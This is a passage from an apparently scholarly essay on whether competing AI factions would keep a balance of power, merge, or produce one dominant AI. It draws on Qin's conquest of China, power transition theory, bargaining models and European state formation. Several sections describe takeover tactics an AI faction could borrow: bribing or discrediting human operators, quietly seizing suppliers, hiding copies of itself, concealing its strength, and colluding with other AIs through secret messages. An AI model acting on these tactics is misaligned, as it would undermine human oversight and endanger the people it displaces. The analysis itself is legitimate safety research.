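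The episode shows that a coalition could still win a campaign, but it is harder to believe that this one could have restored a lasting balance. Its members would have had to stay united for years after the immediate danger passed, and Qin still had its administration and most of its land. The outcome was probably more open in the decades before 284 BC, when Chu could have kept its alliance with Qi, or the other states could have left Qi strong enough to help them later.

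The main alternative to Hui's explanation is geography. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that mountains and seas protected the states of western Europe. Hui replied in 2004 that China had serious barriers too, including the Taihang Mountains and the Yellow and Yangtze rivers, and that these had once helped distinct states to form. But her later essay in The American Interest gives geography more weight, attributing Qin's success partly to the small size of the system, which lay in the central plain of the Yellow River valley. Modellers have tried to test the role of geography by simulating the contest on other terrain.

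Qin's collapse soon after unification suggests that size did matter. The king of Qin, now the First Emperor, sent armies north into the Ordos, inside the great bend of the Yellow River, and south to Guangdong and Guangxi. No rival state was left to balance against him, but the burden of expansion still grew. His subjects owed crushing taxes, military service and forced labour, and those who faced starvation or death if they obeyed had little to lose by rebelling. Revolts spread across the empire after he died, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, about 15 years after Qin conquered the last rival state.

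The empire returned under the Han dynasty, which took over Qin's centralised administration. Hui argues that this administration made it much easier to unite the country again. The fall of a conqueror, then, does not necessarily restore the states it destroyed. But under the strict test in Hui's essay, which requires one government to control all armed force within roughly the territory Qin held in 214 BC, China was unified for only 42 per cent of the time between 221 BC and AD 2000. By that measure, hegemony in China recurred and often lasted a long time, but it fell well short of the perpetual stability that Bostrom thought a singleton might achieve.

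### What an AI faction could copy

Divide-and-conquer diplomacy would carry over to AI factions most directly. A faction could offer each rival, or a human government, a separate deal to stay out of its fights with the others. Chu's mistake in 312 BC was to give up its alliance before it received the land Qin had promised. Anyone in Chu's position would do better to insist on receiving what was promised first, or on an exchange in stages, but that protects only against a stronger side that breaks the deal early, and a faction might keep every promise until it no longer needed the other party.

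Qin repeatedly used bribery to remove capable enemy commanders, and a faction could plausibly do something similar. If factions still depended on people to run data centres, supply chips or authorise spending, one faction could bribe or discredit the people a rival relied on. It could also encroach piecemeal by buying or quietly taking over suppliers and facilities, each too minor to justify a joint response.

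Self-strengthening might be easier for an AI faction than it was for Qin. Qin needed generations to build an administration that reached every household, and it had to use rewards and terror to make its officials and soldiers obey. A faction made up of copies of one system could staff whatever it captured with more copies, provided that the copies kept the same goals. But Qin's method of preventing recovery might work less well against AI factions. A defeated faction that had hidden a copy of itself could return as soon as it obtained enough hardware, whereas an army that has lost its men cannot fight again for years.

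The ruin of Qi poses a problem for humans who want to preserve a balance of power. Waltz's reasoning would have them side with the weaker faction against the stronger, as the states that joined Qin against Qi did in 284 BC. Those states correctly judged that Qi had been the greatest threat so far, but didn't foresee that Qin would become the greatest threat once Qi was gone. To avoid the same mistake, humans would need to know how quickly each faction was growing as well as how strong it was, and they would have reason to stop short of destroying the leader. If factions concealed their strength, their growth would be hard to judge. It could also be hard to stop in time if an ally wanted revenge, as Yan did against Qi for meddling in Yan's internal strife.

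## The case that dominance rises and declines in turn

Some scholars regard a balance among roughly equal states as the exception. In their view, one state normally dominates the others and shapes the rules they live under until another state outgrows it. A great war often follows, and its outcome decides which state leads next. If they are right, a balance is mostly a dangerous interval between two periods of dominance.

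### Why equal power is dangerous

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958. He pictured international politics as a pyramid, with the dominant nation at the top and the other great powers just below it. In his account, the dominant nation and its supporters made the existing order and take most of its benefits. States that grow strong later had no part in making that order, and the older powers rarely offer them more than a small share of the benefits. Organski called these states dissatisfied and expected them to start the major wars.

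In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1981) traced national power to population, economic productivity and the government's ability to gather resources for its own purposes. Because countries develop at different times, a large latecomer can overtake the leader without conquering anyone. A dissatisfied state that is still far behind would lose a war, and a satisfied one has little reason to fight. War is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes roughly as powerful as the leader, since it then has a fair chance of winning and much to gain.

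Organski and Kugler contradict Waltz fairly directly. He thought a system with two great powers was the most stable, whereas they thought a major war was most likely when one of two nearly equal powers was overtaking the other. They expected peace when the leader was far ahead. Humans dealing with two AI factions would get conflicting advice from these theories. Waltz's reasoning implies that they should help the weaker faction, which would also keep their own support valuable, but Organski's implies that this help could bring the factions closer to war.

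### What *The War Ledger* found

Organski and Kugler compared three accounts of what precedes a major war. Balance-of-power theorists expected war when power was unequal. Supporters of collective security, the idea behind the League of Nations, expected peace when all the other states were ready to unite against an aggressor. Power transition theorists expected war to be most likely when rival states were nearly equal in power. To test these accounts, they measured each state's power by the size of its economy and followed changes over periods of about twenty years. The wars they studied included the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and the two world wars.

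They concluded that the power transition account fitted best, and that leading contenders fought one another only when one was overtaking the other. In 1958 Organski had expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but he changed his mind because the new data suggested that it attacked afterwards.

Organski and Kugler's most surprising finding was that defeated states made up their enormous losses in less than two decades, by which time all the combatants stood roughly where they would have been without the war. They called this the phoenix factor. It suggests that differences in growth do more than victory to decide the long-run order. However, the evidence comes from wars in which the victors let the defeated powers survive as states. Qin killed its enemies' soldiers and annexed their land to prevent such a recovery.

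Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, extended the test back to 1648–1815 and added the strength of each side's likely allies. As the weaker side rose from 15 per cent of the stronger side's power to equality, the estimated probability of war rose from about 62 to 96 per cent. These figures are less precise than they look, because Kim split large wars into pairs of opposing states. The years from 1800 to 1815 alone supplied ten pairs, and the governments in them did not decide independently. The index of power combined army size, population and sea power but did not measure wealth directly.

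Counting allies also makes the disagreement with Waltz less clear. When a coalition forms and matches the strongest state, Waltz sees a return to balance, while Kim sees a warning of war. Both can be right, because a coalition may have to fight to stop a potential hegemon.

### Why leaders stop expanding and then decline

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state with growing power expands until the next gain would cost more than it is worth. An empire can be very profitable as a whole and still lose by adding one more province. Hui names distance as the most central of the rising costs, because a state's strength fades the farther it acts from home. Gilpin also pointed out that conquered territory can drain the conqueror's economy.

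Expansion then stops, but the leader must still maintain its position. The book's chapter *Equilibrium and Decline*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2010, assumes that the cost of doing so tends to rise faster than the leader's capacity to pay. Meanwhile, the leader's technology spreads. According to an essay on the website E-IR, Gilpin argues that rising powers can adopt this technology and so grow abnormally fast.

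Gilpin argues that rising costs eventually stop expansion, but they protect other states only if they exceed the benefits before those states are conquered. Qin's administration kept conquest profitable until no rivals were left, and the crushing costs came afterwards.

Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traced the idea of this cycle to Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Sparta had led Greece when power rested on farming and land armies. Navies, trade and city walls then favoured Athens. Sparta could not easily make the same changes, because its economy depended on enslaved labourers, the Helots, and its rulers feared that opening up their society would set off a revolt. The Spartans went to war because they came to believe that their position would only get worse, although some historians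 think that Athenian power had already peaked. Sparta won, but the war exhausted both sides, and Macedon later conquered Greece.

Gilpin named three such wars in modern Europe: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War. His account only loosely fits the idea of successive hegemons. The Thirty Years' War defeated the Habsburg bid for empire and left a balance-of-power system. The wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon left an equilibrium on the continent, while Britain dominated the seas and world trade.

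The political scientist George Modelski based his theory of long cycles on sea power. He argued that about once a century a global war produces a new world leader, whose advantage then wears away. With William Thompson, he counted a state as a global power only if it held at least a tenth of the navies able to operate worldwide. Jack Levy, in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XII-2*, reports strong evidence that over five centuries great powers generally balanced against very high concentrations of power in Europe but rarely against the leading global power. Waltz's theory may therefore fit land rivalries better, and Modelski's maritime ones. A distant naval leader threatened other states' independence less than a large army next door did.

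### How well the record supports the cycle

In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) reject most of this. They find that power transitions are rare, usually peaceful, and more often a result of war than a cause. They also find that no state has been able for any extended period to order the system to suit itself at the other major powers' expense. However, Organski's "dominant" state only had to be stronger than any other and benefit most from the existing rules. It did not have to control the others' foreign policies, so dominance in his sense can rise and decline while every great power stays independent.

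Lebow's separate study of wars since 1648, *The Past and Future of War*, concludes that rising and dominant powers fought far more often for standing than for security or material gain. It finds no support for power transition theory or balance-of-power theory.

In the best-known peaceful transition, the US economy passed Britain's between 1875 and 1880. Power transition theorists argue that war did not follow because the United States was satisfied. It profited from the British-led order and shared many of Britain's institutions. That is plausible, but Levy notes that researchers have never agreed on how to measure satisfaction. They have compared states' alliances and the interest rates states pay, and both measures have drawn serious objections. Without an agreed measure, it is too easy to call a rising state satisfied because it did not fight. By 1895, when the two countries quarrelled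 over Venezuela's border, Germany had become the greater threat to Britain, which gave Britain another reason for restraint.

The First World War also fits power transition theory badly. Its proponents treated the war as Germany's challenge to Britain, but the naval race between the two was largely over by 1912, and German leaders worried more about Russia's growth. J. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to DiCicco and colleagues, defends the theory as a claim about probabilities. He says later tests, which covered many more states as well as civil wars, consistently found war more likely near parity. But this doesn't explain why the parties fight instead of striking a deal that reflects their new strengths. Levy objects that the theory has no account of bargaining.

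### The commitment problem

War destroys things, so some peaceful division should always leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon showed that the two sides may still fight if their relative power is about to change, even when they agree about each other's strength and intentions.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 a year for two years. A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance next year. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. If B fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of 200, minus 10, or 130. If it waits, fighting next year would be worth only 20 per cent of 100, minus 10, or 10, so A will offer it 10 and B will accept. Even if A gives up the entire prize this year, B ends up with only 110 by waiting, so it does better to attack now.

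Both would prefer an agreement that gave B 70 each year. Over the two years, B would get 140 instead of the 130 it could expect from war, and A would get 60 instead of 50. But next year A could cut B's share to 10, and nobody could stop it. Because A cannot commit itself to the agreement, B attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if A never plans to attack.

If A's chance rose only to 50 per cent, B could expect 40 next year, and A could avoid war by giving B at least 90 now. B would also wait, even with the larger shift, if war would take more than 40 from each side.

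Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be A's chances of winning before and after a single shift, let *C* be B's cost of war, and let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight both sides give the next period relative to the present one. Provided that after the shift B would still rather fight than surrender everything, it attacks at once if *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − *δ*)². A smaller shift is enough to cause war when both sides care more about the future.

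The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war of this kind. Fearon distinguishes preventive war from pre-emption, in which each side fears that the other will strike first, and finds pre-emption alone a less convincing cause. Even in July 1914, leaders who greatly overrated the value of striking first did not think that one side would have to attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. Powell (2006) later argued that the same mechanism underlies preventive war, pre-emption, and disputes over things that are themselves a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938.

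In a multipolar order, a leader whose advantage is shrinking therefore has a reason to attack while it is still ahead. If it loses, dominance passes to another state, much as Gilpin expected. If it wins and keeps what it takes, the diffusion of power that was about to restore the balance will instead have ended it by prompting the leader to attack.

### Humans as the declining power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with different goals and roughly human-level power. Humanity is the declining side because Goldstein expects AI to gain strength as developers add data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AI systems improve themselves. Humans could not trust a bargain made today, because the AI systems would later be strong enough to rewrite it.

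Some of the most likely bargains would change the balance of power. AI systems would become weaker if they accepted an off-switch and stronger if humans allowed them some self-improvement. Either concession could leave the side that made it less able to resist the next demand. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, measuring those capabilities better, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, so that both sides have some reason to expect a deal to last.

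Some of the sources of growth Goldstein lists are more dangerous than others. Fearon found in later work that rational rivals can often bargain their way through gradual shifts in power, so smooth, predictable progress would leave much more room for repeated small settlements than sudden jumps would. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems that humans could plausibly fight. Once AI systems would lose almost nothing by going to war, they would have little reason to offer anything for peace.

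His two-sided model leaves out rivalry among AI factions, which could ease the commitment problem for a time. A faction might keep its promises to humans because they could otherwise support a rival. That protection would weaken as human support mattered less, and it would end if one faction won. The factions would also face the commitment problem with one another, as would states competing to build AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states.

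### Whether an AI hegemon would decline

The leaders in Organski's and Modelski's cycles mostly lost ground to states they had never controlled. Britain, for example, could not have stopped the United States or Germany from industrialising. An AI faction that was only the strongest of several could decline in the same way. But a faction that ruled all the others would have no rivals outside its control, so each of the usual causes of decline has to be examined separately to see whether it would still apply.

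Ruling would probably take fewer resources than before. A faction could govern distant sites with copies of itself, so it would not have to buy the loyalty of governors or wait weeks for their reports. It would still need to guard power plants, chip factories and data centres against sabotage, and to check that its copies still shared its goals. This work might take more resources as the faction expanded, but they could remain small compared with what it controlled.

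Rivals can catch up with a hegemon by imitation only if they are free to imitate it. Factions that kept their own hardware and researchers might catch up however far ahead the hegemon started, but a hegemon that controlled all the advanced chips could forbid them to try. The phoenix factor is weak evidence that rivals would recover under such control, because the defeated states in *The War Ledger* recovered with their own people, skills and governments.

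A dominant AI could become complacent, as dominant states can. Duan observes in *Power transition in process* that dominant states struggle to identify future challengers, partly because a rising state may accommodate them early on to avoid hostility. A weaker AI faction could do the same, and might hide its abilities better than a state can hide its factories. The dominant AI might also struggle to adapt, as Sparta did. If it feared that a more capable version of itself would have different goals, it might refuse to upgrade, and a rival willing to take that risk could overtake it.

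A ruler's death can end a hegemony, as when Qin's empire collapsed soon after its founder died. An AI hegemon need not die, but it would face a kind of succession whenever it replaced its models. If a new version inherited the hardware but not the old goals, control would pass to a different faction without a war. If only some of the copies changed, the hegemon could split into rivals, and competition would begin again.

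A split might restore some human leverage, but only if humans had survived the period of dominance and still controlled something that one of the new factions needed. The split also might not come for a very long time, because a hegemon that reliably passed its goals to its successors and left nobody free to catch up would have removed the main reasons earlier leaders declined.

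## What writers on AI expect: one winner, a merger or lasting rivalry

Whether an AI hegemon would eventually decline matters only if one emerges, and writers on AI disagree about whether one will. Some expect one AI to overpower the rest. Others expect rival AIs to combine by agreement, which could also produce a singleton, and others expect them to keep competing.

### One AI wins

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend towards larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The trend alone proves little, since Europe's states also grew larger and fewer without any of them ruling the rest.

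In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that an AI with such an advantage would probably use it to form a singleton. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his argument for how a project could get that far ahead. In some historical cases, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far weaker when the leader becomes superintelligent.

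There is less historical evidence for the second step, because the state that came closest to such an advantage did not use it. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's discussion, notes that the mathematician John von Neumann called for a preventive nuclear war and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported one. The US government instead proposed in 1946 to put nuclear weapons under an international agency, and Stalin refused because the United States and its allies could have outvoted him.

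Bostrom thinks the concerns that restrained the Americans from attacking the Soviet Union would restrain an AI less. People dislike staking everything on a gamble, a government that starts a war may split, and bombing some 20 Soviet cities would have killed an appalling number of people. An AI might care less about risk, have no internal factions, and be able to disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

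The point about risk depends on the AI's goals. Suppose a faction holds 60 of the world's 100 units of resources and has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war for all of them, but would be left with nothing if it lost. If it values every unit equally, war is worth 70 on average and peace 60, so it attacks. If it values its holdings by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, war is worth 7 on average and peace about 7.7, so it holds back. An AI could value resources in either way. But even the cautious faction attacks once its chance of winning passes about 77 per cent, so caution mainly protects rivals when the leader lacks a decisive advantage.

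Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who model the contest by comparing how long attack and defence take, also expect a leader to attack unless failure would harm it badly. A rival left alone might overtake it later. They think a leader would be more hesitant if it faced many rivals or did not know whether it was ahead. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), adds that a leader cannot disable competitors it does not know about, and that rivals can usually build a counterweight faster than the leader can dominate them. The second claim is doubtful for AI, since a cyberattack might take days and a defence against it months. Hidden rivals are a better reason for restraint, because a leader that suspects they exist cannot be sure its advantage is decisive.

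### Rivals merge

In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but their employees still pursue their own interests. Two AIs could avoid both the problems of trading and the conflicting interests within a merged company by building a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, and handing everything over to it. They would have to check the new AI's goals only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

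Suppose again that two factions hold 48 and 46 units of all usable power and humans hold the other 6. Faction A wants to make paperclips and faction B wants to make staples. If they fight, each one's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the war destroys 20 of their 94 units, and the winner takes the rest. A can then expect about 38 units and B about 36. If they merge, and the new AI spends 48 units on paperclips and 46 on staples, each goal gets about 10 more units than it could expect from a war.

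Humans cannot make B a better offer than this. If they joined B, they would have 52 units together against A's 48. If a war destroyed 20 units, they would have a 52 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80, which is worth about 42. B gets 46 from merging, so it would still prefer to merge even if the humans asked for nothing. B could use the human offer to demand a larger share from A, but the humans would gain from that only if B had given them something in advance. After the merger, one AI holds 94 units and humans hold 6. Neither faction has conquered the other, but no rival AI remains to compete for human support.

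The outcome would be less certain if the stronger side always won. B and the humans could then count on all 80 units, and B could give the humans up to 34 and still keep as much as the merger offered it. A would have to offer B more or bid for the humans' help itself. A weak party can therefore compete with a merger only if its help makes victory much more likely, and adding a little strength rarely does that in a real war.

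The factions would also have to agree on how to combine their goals. Suppose an AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.51 and staples 0.49. If each extra paperclip or staple is worth as much as the last, and both take the same resources to make, the AI will make only paperclips, so B, the faction that wants staples, would refuse. If each doubling of output is equally valuable, so that the AI maximises 0.51 log *x* + 0.49 log *y*, where *x* and *y* are the resources it puts into each, it will divide its resources 51 to 49.

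Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described a similar failure. In his example, each of two AIs succeeds only if it turns at least 60 per cent of the universe into its chosen object, so both fail if they divide the universe equally. An AI with their averaged goals would pursue whichever object offered the better chance of success, so the AI that expected to lose out would never agree to merge. The two AIs could avoid this problem by drawing lots before building the new AI and giving it only the winner's goal, provided the loser could not back out afterwards.

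In another of Dai's examples, the AIs disagree about facts. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination of a safe, but their guesses differ. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and a try costs 2. On its own, each AI would try its guess, because the expected value of 2.7 exceeds the cost. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, for an expected value of 1.35, and would leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore prefer to stay separate. Disagreements like this would complicate a merger, but the AIs could agree, as part of its terms, to try both guesses.

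Verification is a more serious obstacle. An AI can show a rival one program while running another. Dai's proposal partly avoids this, because both sides can watch the new AI being built. They could then transfer their resources to it in stages and shut themselves down. Staged transfers would also ease the commitment problem that Fearon described, since neither side would have to give up much before the other did. But developers train today's AIs instead of writing out their goals, and nobody can yet read those goals reliably from the billions of numbers that training produces. Even if both sides could verify the new AI perfectly, one might have hidden a copy of itself or some spare hardware.

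Dai saw another limit to merging. Some AIs might merge by rewriting their goals to match, but they might need a trusted third party to check that each had done so. Once only two were left, there would be no third party, so merging could stop at two powers, the arrangement Waltz thought most stable.

If people cannot verify an AI's goals, other AIs of similar ability probably cannot either. Mergers would then become practical only after AIs had become much better than people at reading minds like their own, which would give humans some time to bargain. Research on reading AI goals would help humans check AIs' promises to them, but it could also shorten that time.

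### Whether AIs would side with one another against humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superintelligence with present methods, think it is hard to predict whether there will be one dominant AI or several. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that having several would not protect humans. The AIs might reach agreements with one another by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves to be easier to trust, or building a joint successor. Humans could not join such an agreement because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

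The economist Robin Hanson hoped that humans could live among AIs much as retirees live in a foreign country, protected by the laws the AIs used to keep peace among themselves. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the laws would cover humans anyway. They argue that AIs could respect one another's property while taking ours, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer steals from other people.

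Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that existing law leaves humans and misaligned AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does. Changing the law might therefore help to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that legal rights are no protection without the power to enforce them. They imagine a city whose laws give mice control over every important decision, and expect that people would soon be running it anyway.

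Yudkowsky and Soares are equally sceptical of setting AIs to watch one another. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the same supplement, compares this to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by children. The children can pay informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths can seize it. They add that separately trained AIs can already send one another secret messages. They expect misaligned AIs to be most tempted to collude when humans are close to building an aligned superintelligence, because those AIs would never get another chance.

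AIs would not need to like or trust one another for this to happen. They could exchange thousands of proposals in the time humans took to make one, so they could answer any human offer before humans could improve it. But the argument is weaker if some powerful AIs care even partly about people. Those AIs would share a goal, which could make them natural allies, whereas the fully misaligned ones would share only a wish not to lose. That wish can still hold an alliance together for a while, as it did for the capitalist and communist states that fought Hitler.

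The AIs would also gain little by robbing humans who were already weak. In the paperclip example, A and B would each get about 3 units by dividing what humans hold, but about 10 by merging and so avoiding war. They would cooperate mainly to avoid that war, and humans would lose their leverage as a side effect.

Partial alignment could survive a merger, though leverage would not. If B wanted to devote a tenth of its resources to human welfare, 4.6 units would go to human welfare under the joint goal, even though humans had no part in the negotiations. It is therefore worth trying to give every AI some concern for people, even if none can be fully aligned. However, the AIs easiest for humans to control may be left out of a merger. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that does not.

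### Rivalry lasts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an opposing view in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves, and that a small group with a lead will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He expected alliances to share technology even in wartime, until there were at most a handful of competing factions. He estimated that a team with a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would have to become about 100 times as productive.

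The outcome depends largely on how fast AIs improve and how long the leader's head start is. A leader three months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if AI abilities double every six months, and about 8,000 times as capable if they double every week. Slower growth is more likely because training new models and obtaining chips and electricity take time, but an AI that could improve itself without retraining might avoid some of those delays.

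A leader would then have to dominate its rivals before they caught up. Buying up all the computing power or winning control of governments would probably take too long in a close race. The leader might be able to sabotage its rivals' computers in time, so whether rivalry lasts depends heavily on how well AI developers can keep intruders out.

If the leader failed to win quickly, weaker AIs could combine against it. Players in multiplayer strategy games do this when each would lose to the leader alone, and the contest often settles into two evenly matched blocs. But these players can see roughly who is ahead, talk at any time and care mainly about winning. The states that Qin conquered kept fighting one another, although they also understood the case for combining. AIs might communicate as easily as the players do but be unable to tell how strong the others were.

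The case for lasting rivalry thus depends on AIs cooperating well enough to stop a leader but not well enough to merge. This is possible because a coalition only has to last as long as the danger, while a merger is meant to be permanent. But if AIs kept getting better at making binding agreements, the skill that had helped them preserve the balance could eventually let them merge and end it.

Rivalry could also last because no single strategy works best everywhere. A predator that becomes too successful, for example, runs short of prey, and the surviving prey evolve defences against it. This reason for rivalry would disappear if the most intelligent AI could do everything its rivals did and more, since it could create its own specialists and would not need independent partners. But intelligence cannot copy everything, since knowing exactly how a president won office would not make an AI president.

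Even a long rivalry might not be permanent. The blog post *Superintelligence* (2020) summarises Bostrom's chapter on multipolar worlds, which gives two ways such a world could still become a singleton. A second technological leap could give one AI a decisive advantage, or the AIs could unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

### Which outcome would be safer for humans

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a case in which one AI in ten is aligned, and tentatively conclude from it that humans would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. They accept that if persistent conflict were likely enough, humans would do better to take a single gamble on one AI.

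Suppose humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving with a single winner, and that with several AIs they have a 50 per cent chance without persistent conflict and none with it. Several AIs are then safer as long as the probability of persistent conflict is below 80 per cent. If the chance of surviving without such conflict is only 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

The comparison also assumes that whether one AI is aligned is largely independent of whether another is. If developers use similar training methods and those methods fail, all their AIs may be misaligned. In the extreme case, where a single shared flaw determines whether all of them are aligned, a hundred AIs are no more likely than one to include an aligned AI. Using different training methods would therefore improve human safety more than adding more similar AIs.

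Competition might also gradually weaken alignment. If two AIs started at the same size, and one grew by 10 per cent a year while the other spent some of its income on people and grew by 9 per cent, the first would be about two and a half times as large after a century. On the other hand, developers who built a series of AIs, none of them dominant, could learn from early mistakes, whereas a singleton might allow no second attempt.

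Bostrom thinks a good singleton could bring large benefits, such as preventing arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space. But he warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly governed country today may lose people to better-run neighbours, copy their reforms or fall behind them, but a singleton would have no neighbours. Security measures that stopped a misaligned AI from disabling its rivals would also stop an aligned one from doing so. Anyone who wants to strengthen those measures is therefore betting that several AIs would be safer than whichever one would otherwise win.

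### What foreign-policy experts expect

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a Council on Foreign Relations survey on how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035. The council, an American think tank, emailed its individual and corporate members and a network of foreign-policy institutes abroad, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents placed their forecast on a scale from 0 to 100, with only two or three actors able to build such systems at one end and dozens able to do so independently at the other.

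Among respondents, 46 per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected diffusion. Only 10 per cent chose a middle score, between 40 and 60. The paper suggests that respondents may have disagreed about whether larger models would keep improving, or may have understood "diffusion" differently.

Among the 95 respondents aged 65 or older, 32 per cent expected concentration, compared with 61 per cent of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49. Among all respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57 per cent expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion came from the oldest respondents. Of those who gave a location, 84 per cent were North American, and only 17 per cent of those who described their work named AI or computer science as their main field.

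The survey provides little evidence about whether a singleton will form, because even the most concentrated answer left two or three builders. It also included no question about AI factions, which need not follow company lines. AIs built by dozens of companies could end up with the same goals, and several AIs built by one company could become rivals.

Respondents agreed much more about governance. The average forecast was 32 on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries followed common, enforceable rules, and more than 80 per cent of respondents chose a score below 50. If they are right, in 2035 the states and companies building these systems will have no strong common authority to enforce agreements between them.

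## How Europe's hundreds of polities became a few dozen states

Bostrom cites the long trend towards larger political units in support of an eventual singleton, and Europe offers the best evidence for that trend. Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The number has roughly doubled since then. If it had kept falling at the same proportional rate, only one unit would be left soon after 2300.

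### What Tilly counted and how he explained it

The number of European states in 1500 depends on what counts as a state. Germany alone had 69 free cities, along with duchies, principalities and bishoprics, most of which owed some allegiance to the Holy Roman Emperor but ran their own affairs. The total approaches 500 if each is counted separately, but is lower if the empire and other loose unions are treated as single states. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), a blog essay, gives a range of 80 to 500 for 1490 and a figure of about 30 for 1890. Tilly later used a figure of about 200 for the start of the period. The number of states therefore fell by between 60 and 95 per cent, and the average state's population rose from about 300,000 to 7.7 million.

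Tilly attributed the decline mainly to the rising cost of war. A medieval lord could defy a king from behind stone walls, because catapults did little damage to the walls and a besieging army often ran out of food or fell ill before the defenders gave in. By the mid-fifteenth century, cannon could break the walls down. The French used cannon to expel the English from Normandy and Aquitaine in 1450–53, and Louis XI used them against the castles of the dukes of Burgundy in 1477. To stay independent, a ruler now needed a field army, guns and thicker fortifications, all of which cost far more than a castle and a few knights.

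Rulers needed revenue to pay for war, and to collect it they needed officials who could assess property and keep accounts. Rulers who could not pay lost land to those who could. Tilly stressed that nobody planned the national state. Rulers fought to check or overcome their competitors, and the state grew out of their efforts to extract the means of war from their subjects and to help merchants who could lend to them.

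### Why so many small states lasted

If Tilly was right, small states should have become much less likely to survive once gunpowder made war expensive. Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) tests this against the borders of all European states from 1100 to 1790. Abramson counts a territory as a state if it can tax, has its own executive and is not under foreign occupation. German free cities therefore count as states regardless of their legal obligations to the emperor, as does Brittany before the French crown absorbed it.

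The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for that increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than Malta. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Abramson found no sign that the new methods of warfare changed this.

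His explanation is that before mass conscription, money could buy soldiers as well as guns. In the fourteenth century, the della Scala family, lords of Verona, had twice the tax income of England, and in the fifteenth, Venice's revenue was 60 per cent greater than France's. Small states multiplied along a belt of trading cities that ran from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy. Outside that belt, their number began to fall in the early fifteenth century.

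Small states could also fight together, though not always well. In 1385 the Swabian League, an alliance of German cities, raised more than 12,000 infantry. In 1388 it lost at Döffingen to a smaller force of allied lords, partly because about forty commissioners, one for each city, had to approve its manoeuvres on the battlefield.

Tilly and Abramson can both be right, because most states stayed small while much of the land passed to a few large ones. On Abramson's maps, the number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790. Over the same period, the chance that two points picked at random in Europe lay in the same state rose from 9 to 23 per cent. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear during wars, as Tilly would expect, but large states were more likely to disappear in peacetime, often because two dynasties had joined.

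Many small states survived for centuries beside powers that could have crushed them, which might give some comfort to humans living among AI factions. But Verona and Venice could hire soldiers from captains who worked for whoever paid. If the AI factions controlled every system capable of fighting, humans could not buy protection without depending on one of them.

### How states disappeared

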